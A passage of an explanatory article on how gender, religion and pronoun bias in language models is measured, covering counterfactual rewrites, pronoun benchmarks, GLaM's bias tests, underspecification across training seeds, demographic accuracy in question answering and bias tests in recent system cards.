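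The team prompted LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, with a few example rewrites, the comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". The model returned up to sixteen rewrites of each comment. An automatic filter discarded any that differed too much from the original in wording or meaning, or that still seemed to refer to the identity, and human raters assessed the best of the rest. A counterfactual counted as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to the identity, was as harmless as the original and stayed reasonably close to it in meaning. The team then compared the toxicity scores of the original and the good counterfactual.

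The model could make changes that a word list would not. In one comment, it replaced headscarves with yarmulkes and changed "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man" to match. Another comment said that some people are born transgender, and the model changed this to "born left-handed".

They compared it with two simpler methods on 200 comments about Islam. Substitution replaced words from a list with Christian equivalents, and ablation deleted them.

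| Method | Good counterfactuals | Mean change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Language model | 62.3% | −0.15 |
| Ablation | 33.0% | −0.17 |

Substitution produced the most usable sentences but the smallest change in toxicity. Fryer and colleagues suggest that Perspective may score mentions of all religions as similarly toxic. If so, replacing *Islamic* with *Christian* would hide most of the problem, because both versions would have raised scores. The language model sometimes left religion out, which exposed more of the effect.

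However, ablation also relies on a word list, and it produced the largest change. This suggests that the choice of comparison matters more than whether a language model does the rewriting. The averages also aren't strictly comparable, because each covers only the comments that the method rewrote successfully, and ablation mostly succeeded on easy ones. The language model's advantage over ablation was that it worked for nearly twice as many comments.

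The team then tried other identities, with up to 100 comments each for the language model but only 20 each for substitution.

| Identity | Good: language model | Good: substitution | Toxicity change: language model | Toxicity change: substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 48.5% | 50% | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Transgender | 36.4% | 35% | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Judaism | 50.5% | 50% | −0.11 | −0.04 |
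| Islam | 58.5% | 80% | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Substitution kept its lead only on Islam. For transgender people, the list replaced *transgender* with *cisgender*, the word for people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. But English speakers seldom use that word unless transgender people are already the subject. Most writers would just say "athletes", so a sentence about "cisgender athletes" still brings to mind the debate about transgender ones. Because the sentence still implies the identity it no longer names, a classifier could still react to it. The language model did little better. Raters found no remaining reference to transgender people in only 44% of its versions, against 42% for substitution.

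On sexual orientation and transgender identity, substitution also produced slightly larger changes in toxicity than the language model. But the substitution figure for transgender people comes from seven comments, and Fryer and colleagues say the samples are too small to draw firm conclusions. Three authors did all the rating. They included men, women and non-binary people, but all were white citizens of Western countries, which the team says may have affected what they saw as a neutral replacement. The automatic filter was also weak. In 105 of 200 cases where raters had rejected its first choice, one author found a plausible alternative further down the list.

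### Newer tests with more pronouns

Since 2025, several groups have tested singular *they* alongside neopronouns, newer forms such as *xe* and *ze*. The simplest tests state a person's pronouns and ask the model to use them. In the 2023 version of MISGENDERED, one such benchmark, models chose the right form 75.9% of the time for *he* and *she*, 31.0% for *they* and 7.6% for neopronouns. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and three other models. Accuracy had improved notably for *he*, *she* and *they*, but was still inconsistent for neopronouns.

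Tang and colleagues also added a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and decides whether Alex is male, female or non-binary. The task is meant to show whether a model ignores the pronoun and relies on the name. But it also rewards a system for guessing someone's gender, which is close to what Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid. And its answer key is correct only if a pronoun always reveals a person's gender identity.

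Models rarely use neopronouns or singular *they* unprompted. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 models with eleven sets of pronouns. When a prompt mentioned only a friend's job or hobby, no model produced a neopronoun, and *they* seldom made up more than 10% of the pronouns for jobs. Several newer models favoured *she* over *he*; in Claude 4 Sonnet's responses about jobs, 72% of the pronouns were *she* and 26% were *he*. The pronoun used in a mathematics problem made little difference to most models' accuracy.

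To get the index's best score for stereotypes, a model would have to use every set of pronouns equally often, except *they*, which Shan and colleagues leave out of that calculation. It would have to refer to a friend as *thon* as often as *she*. A bias statement is supposed to identify who is harmed, and it is hard to say whom a lower-scoring model would harm.

Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, studied a more ordinary use of language models, rewriting a text in a different style. They had 100 people write 640 short texts, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to make each one journalistic or humorous. When the original used *he* or *she*, the models got the person's gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it used *they* or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, usually the stereotypical one. They also mistook singular *they* for a plural, turning a neighbour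 called Mr. Jackson into "the Jacksons". Both models are dated, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

A second person in the text makes the task much harder. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models in German, where articles and nouns also indicate gender. The models were almost perfect with *er* and *sie* (he and she), and could repeat a neopronoun once the text had used it. But their accuracy fell sharply for every set of pronouns when other sentences described someone with different ones, and most errors repeated that other person's pronoun. People who checked a sample of 600 items got them all right. None of the models was newer than 2024, but Mewes and colleagues cite separate work by Gautam in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, barely beat chance on the English version.

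Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, examined the internal workings of ten open models to find the cause. They found three competing processes. One links the pronoun to the right person, another repeats the most recent pronoun, and the third follows the stereotype for the person's job. Together they accounted for at least 91% of the models' choices. The team left out neopronouns because they are rare in training data and models usually break them into fragments, so the explanation covers only *he*, *she* and *they*.

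Newer models are good at understanding *they* in other people's writing. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, collected 174 real uses from Reddit and asked people and models whether each was plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") or about one specific person. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, got 94.5% right, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of 48 people. The model was less accurate when *they* meant a specific person than when it was plural, but still no worse than the better human annotators. These results are compatible with the poor results with two people, because recognising what one pronoun means is a different task from remembering which pronoun belongs to whom. The specific uses also include people whose gender the writer didn't know, so the score doesn't directly measure how models treat non-binary people.

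The annotators in Hartmann's study made most of their mistakes on generic *they*, some of them because of the way the categories were defined. The instructions classed *everyone* and *no one* as plural, but many annotators thought these words better fitted the definition of generic. The models tended to follow the instructions. The annotators' comments persuaded Hartmann to revise the categories for future work.

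## Bias tests within the evaluation of large models

Developers had to fine-tune BERT separately for each task, so a tester could at least ask what a particular copy would be used for. That question is harder to answer for general-purpose models. Google's GLaM could answer trivia questions, complete stories or resolve pronouns without any fine-tuning, given at most a few examples in its prompt. Webster and 26 co-authors introduced it in *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that researchers had not yet agreed on how to measure bias in such models, and that models with so many uses should be assessed on "a range of metrics", of which they chose three.

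### Three tests of GLaM

In the first test, GLaM continued prompts such as "She was very" 800 times each, and a program counted the adjectives and adverbs. The most common word for *she* was *pretty* (232 times), and *beautiful* came fourth. Neither was in the top ten for *he*, where the most common were *much* and *great*. In a similar test on religions, *violent* made the top ten for Islam and for no other religion. Like DisCo, this method lets the model supply any word. But the team listed the most frequent words without testing the differences for significance, and many of the words, such as *even* and *also*, don't describe people.

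The second test was WinoGender. GLaM resolved 71.7% of the pronouns correctly, a record at the time, compared with 64.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. It scored 70.8% on sentences with *he* and 72.5% on sentences with *she*. It scored 71.7% both on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and on "gotcha" sentences that go against them. Du and colleagues believed that no earlier model had closed the gap between these two kinds of sentence.

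The third test used Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity. The team took 10,000 sentence openings from a dataset based on Reddit and had GLaM continue each one 25 times. More toxic openings led to more toxic continuations. Even when the opening was harmless, at least one of the 25 continuations was very likely to be toxic, and the team warned that one toxic suggestion in a hundred could be a serious problem for a product. Perspective also gives higher scores to harmless mentions of disability, so a model that wrote about disability could look more toxic than it was.

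### What a closed gap proves

Equal accuracy on WinoGender shows that GLaM's mistakes did not follow occupational stereotypes on average, but not that the model had no stereotypes, since it also described women as pretty. Accuracy also reveals a stereotype only when it changes the answer, so a model that slightly favoured the stereotypical answer in every sentence, but never enough to choose the wrong person, would show no gap in accuracy.

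The test is also small. WinoGender has 720 sentences, which gives about 240 each for *he*, *she* and *they*. If the sentences were independent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to eight percentage points between two groups of that size, and could equally hide one. (The sentences come in matched sets, so the comparison may be more precise than that.)

Du and colleagues suggest that large models like GLaM, which use only part of their network for each word, may rely less on superficial correlations. But they give a WinoGender score for only one version of GLaM, so it is unclear whether its design, size or training text explains the result. GPT-4o, a later model, still had a large gender difference on WinoGender in 2025, although on a different measure.

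GLaM's developers trained it without dropout, although Webster and her co-authors had found in 2020 that more dropout reduced most gendered correlations in BERT and ALBERT. The developers left it out because they had far more text than they would use in training, which made dropout's usual protection against memorisation less necessary.

The two cases are hard to compare. BERT was trained on the same text many times and then fine-tuned, whereas neither was true of GLaM. The 2020 study measured a correlation, while the GLaM paper reports accuracy. Most importantly, Du and colleagues report no version of GLaM with dropout, and another training run would have been expensive. Even partly training GLaM took 574 hours on 1,024 specialised chips. Webster also notes in her blog post that BERT's accuracy at coreference began to fall as dropout increased. More generally, she advises developers to evaluate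 carefully after any change to the settings, even one that seems harmless, and this applies to both models.

### Equally accurate models can behave differently

Two training runs with identical settings still produce different models, because each run starts from random numbers and takes its examples in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues explored the consequences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Webster was one of its forty authors.

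They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training data. The procedure is designed to find a model *f* with a low expected error *R*(*f*) on such data. If many models have almost the same low error, which one the developer gets depends on chance. Similarly, *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions, including 5 and 5, and 1 and 9. Adding a second requirement, such as *x* = *y*, would leave only 5 and 5.

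Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which a shortcut makes a model more accurate on its training data. One program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches of skin. The marks predicted the diagnosis in its data, so a program that ignored them would have been less accurate. When a training procedure is underspecified, models that use the shortcut and models that don't are equally accurate, so developers could rule out the shortcut without losing accuracy.

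To test this on language, the team trained BERT Large five times with different seeds. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times for sentence similarity and 20 times for pronoun resolution, which gave 100 models for each task. They then used WinoGender and the sentence-similarity templates from Webster's 2020 study to measure gendered correlations.

| Task | Accuracy | Gendered correlation (*r*) | Rank correlation between the two |
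|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Pronoun resolution | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.08 |

(Accuracy on sentence similarity means correlation with human ratings.)

Across the 100 models, accuracy was almost no help in predicting gendered correlations. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy tended to resemble each other, especially in pronoun resolution, so some of the variation begins before fine-tuning. The pre-trained copies' overall scores on StereoSet, a public test of stereotypes, spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on its leaderboard.

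The same problem appeared in work unrelated to gender. The team trained 15 versions of a program that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, and all were similarly accurate. But when they changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant, performance fell and varied more from version to version. Some versions had evidently relied more than others on hospital routines.

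A bias test can be seen as a kind of reliability test. It checks a requirement that accuracy scores leave out, such as that a model should not use gender to choose between a nurse and a patient. D'Amour and colleagues recommend building such tests around the needs of each application and checking that the results are stable. Stability isn't enough for fairness, since every copy of a model could be biased in the same way, so someone still has to decide which behaviour is harmful.

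### Twenty-five copies of BERT

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a Google follow-up that did not involve Webster, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT Base that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy on WinoGender was fairly steady, at about 63%, but the gendered correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The 2020 comparison of ALBERT Base and ALBERT Large scored only one copy of each, so their order might change if someone trained both models again.

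The team also retested one of the 2020 remedies, counterfactual data augmentation, by training each copy a little longer on text with swapped pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, with almost no change in accuracy.

To check whether this was luck, they used bootstrapping. They drew 25 copies and 60 occupations at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average change in the correlation. The correlation fell in all but about one of 1,000 such draws (*p* = 0.001). This is much stronger evidence for augmentation than a result from a single model.

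Training on swapped text from the beginning lowered the average to 0.19, but the extra improvement could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13). If the team had resampled only the model copies and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the same improvement would have looked convincing (*p* = 0.005). A bias test with few items can therefore mislead even when it is run on many models.

Training 25 copies of a model the size of GLaM would be extremely expensive. But users receive only one copy, which the developer can test directly. Variation between copies matters more when a company trains a replacement, because the old model's score may no longer apply.

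### Accuracy by gender and nationality

Testers can also measure ordinary accuracy separately for each group. In *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (2021), Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber did this for four collections of questions and a leading system for each. They linked the people in each question to Wikidata, a public database, to find their gender, nationality and profession. The table shows the make-up of the test questions that involve a person.

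| Collection | Involving women | Involving people from the US | Accuracy differed significantly by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 27.6% | 58.7% | gender, profession |
| QB (academic quizzes) | 9.9% | 26.3% | profession |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia articles) | 5.2% | 24.9% | none of the three |
| TriviaQA (popular trivia) | 20.3% | 30.9% | profession |

Despite the skew, they found little evidence that the systems were less accurate on women or on any nationality. Natural Questions was the only collection with a significant gender difference, and there the system answered 82% of questions involving women correctly, compared with 71% for men. It did worst on questions that involved both, at 24%.

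They then used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Once they accounted for profession and question difficulty, being male or female had no significant effect. The system was good at questions about entertainers, and many of the women in Natural Questions are entertainers. The overall score for women is therefore a poor measure of how well the system answers questions about women scientists.

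Gor and colleagues call their result an "absence of evidence rather than evidence of absence". By their figures, only about 60 of SQuAD's test questions involve a woman, too few to reveal anything but a large gap. They also left out non-binary people and combinations such as women scientists because there was too little data. GAP had dealt with a similar shortage by balancing the genders, and in their 2021 paper, Gor and colleagues likewise call for more diverse collections of questions.

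### Checking an automatic judge

General-purpose models produce free text, which is slow for people to assess, so testers often use a program such as Perspective and need to know how far to trust it. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Webster helped lead and write, has a useful method for this, although it is not about fairness. The paper studied systems that answer a question and cite a passage in support. Across 1,000 questions, five people judged whether each passage supported the answer, and the team compared the majority verdicts with two automatic scores.

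The first automatic score came from a language model trained to decide whether one text supports another. Across systems, its scores correlated with human judgement at 0.96. The second, a common measure of whether the answer matches a reference answer word for word, correlated at only 0.45, partly because many questions have several valid answers.

However, the better score was much less reliable on individual questions. It also became less trustworthy once a system used it to choose its own passages, because people then rated the results lower than the score predicted. For a bias test, the equivalent precautions would be to compare a sample of automatic verdicts with human ones and to avoid training a model on the score later used to evaluate it.

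### Testing for the many uses

In her blog post, Webster acknowledges that the 2020 techniques cannot catch every problem. She asks for tests that cover a deployed model's many uses, and for safeguards to keep it in line with ethical norms such as Google's AI Principles. She does not describe the safeguards or say who should do the testing. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide the responsibility between the companies that provide a general-purpose system and those that deploy it. They argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for every use, because fairness depends on context, but that providers and deployers can each follow a defined process.

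Webster's published concerns are about unfair or unreliable behaviour. None of the publications listed on *Kellie Webster* is about catastrophic risks from AI, and no public statement of her views on that subject was found.

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 match parts of Webster's advice, though this does not show that she influenced them. The closest match is *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study of care records. It took 617 real descriptions of older people's needs from a London council and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Four models then summarised both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, but Google's Gemma did. In one case, "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" for the man became "subsequent health complications" for the woman. Gemma used the word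 *disabled* 19 times, 18 of them for men.

Rickman followed three of Webster's recommendations by testing a task that people use models for, applying several measures, and saying who might be harmed. Considering who might be harmed changed what the results meant. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman could receive less support if a summary plays down her illnesses. The more negative tone of Gemma's summaries of men could therefore put women at a disadvantage, though without that context it could look like bias against men.

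He also tested his measures before using them. He dropped one sentiment tool because it scored the original texts differently when only the gender changed. The two he kept barely correlated (0.09), although both scored Gemma's output as more negative about men. Some differences were modest. For example, Gemma used words about physical health only 5% more often for men. The study did not test whether social workers would decide differently. Both newer models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

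Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, tested models on a more open-ended task, writing stories. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote 75 story openings about a character in each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. Yet when the team ranked the occupations by their share of male characters, every model's ranking was closer to people's stereotypes than to US employment figures. For GPT-4o the difference was slight (0.57 against 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings).

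The two findings are compatible. Suppose that 95% of the nurses, 80% of the lawyers and 40% of the mechanics in a hypothetical model's output are women. Women are over-represented overall, but the occupations still follow the stereotypical order. The correlation in Webster's 2020 study would detect this order but not the over-representation, because adding the same amount to every occupation leaves *r* unchanged. A simple count of women would detect the over-representation but not the order.

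Chen and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained the models to behave well. In the much older GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, 82% of the characters were men. But GPT-2 XL also differs in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. The study fits Webster's advice to use more than one measure, but it inferred gender from names and counted only men and women. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-generated animal stories, describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT also over-represented women in some stereotypically male fields.

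AI companies publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In July 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 listed one bias test, on "first-person fairness", or whether a chatbot treats users differently depending on who they are. OpenAI's original study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, tested this through users' names, across 66 tasks and with three metrics. The range of tasks is close to Webster's advice to test for many uses, but the study shares a limitation with her 2020 word lists, because it mainly relies on common US names to sort people into two genders.

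Anthropic listed three tests in a 2026 card: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. This follows the advice to use several tests, although two of them concern politics rather than the treatment of social groups. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) calls even-handedness the "lens" through which the company trains and evaluates for bias.

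The political test relies on a language model to grade the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 also graded the answers to 250 of the prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that did not do what the user had asked. A second model can reveal such disagreements, but only a comparison with human ratings, as in the attribution study, would show which grader is closer to people's judgement.
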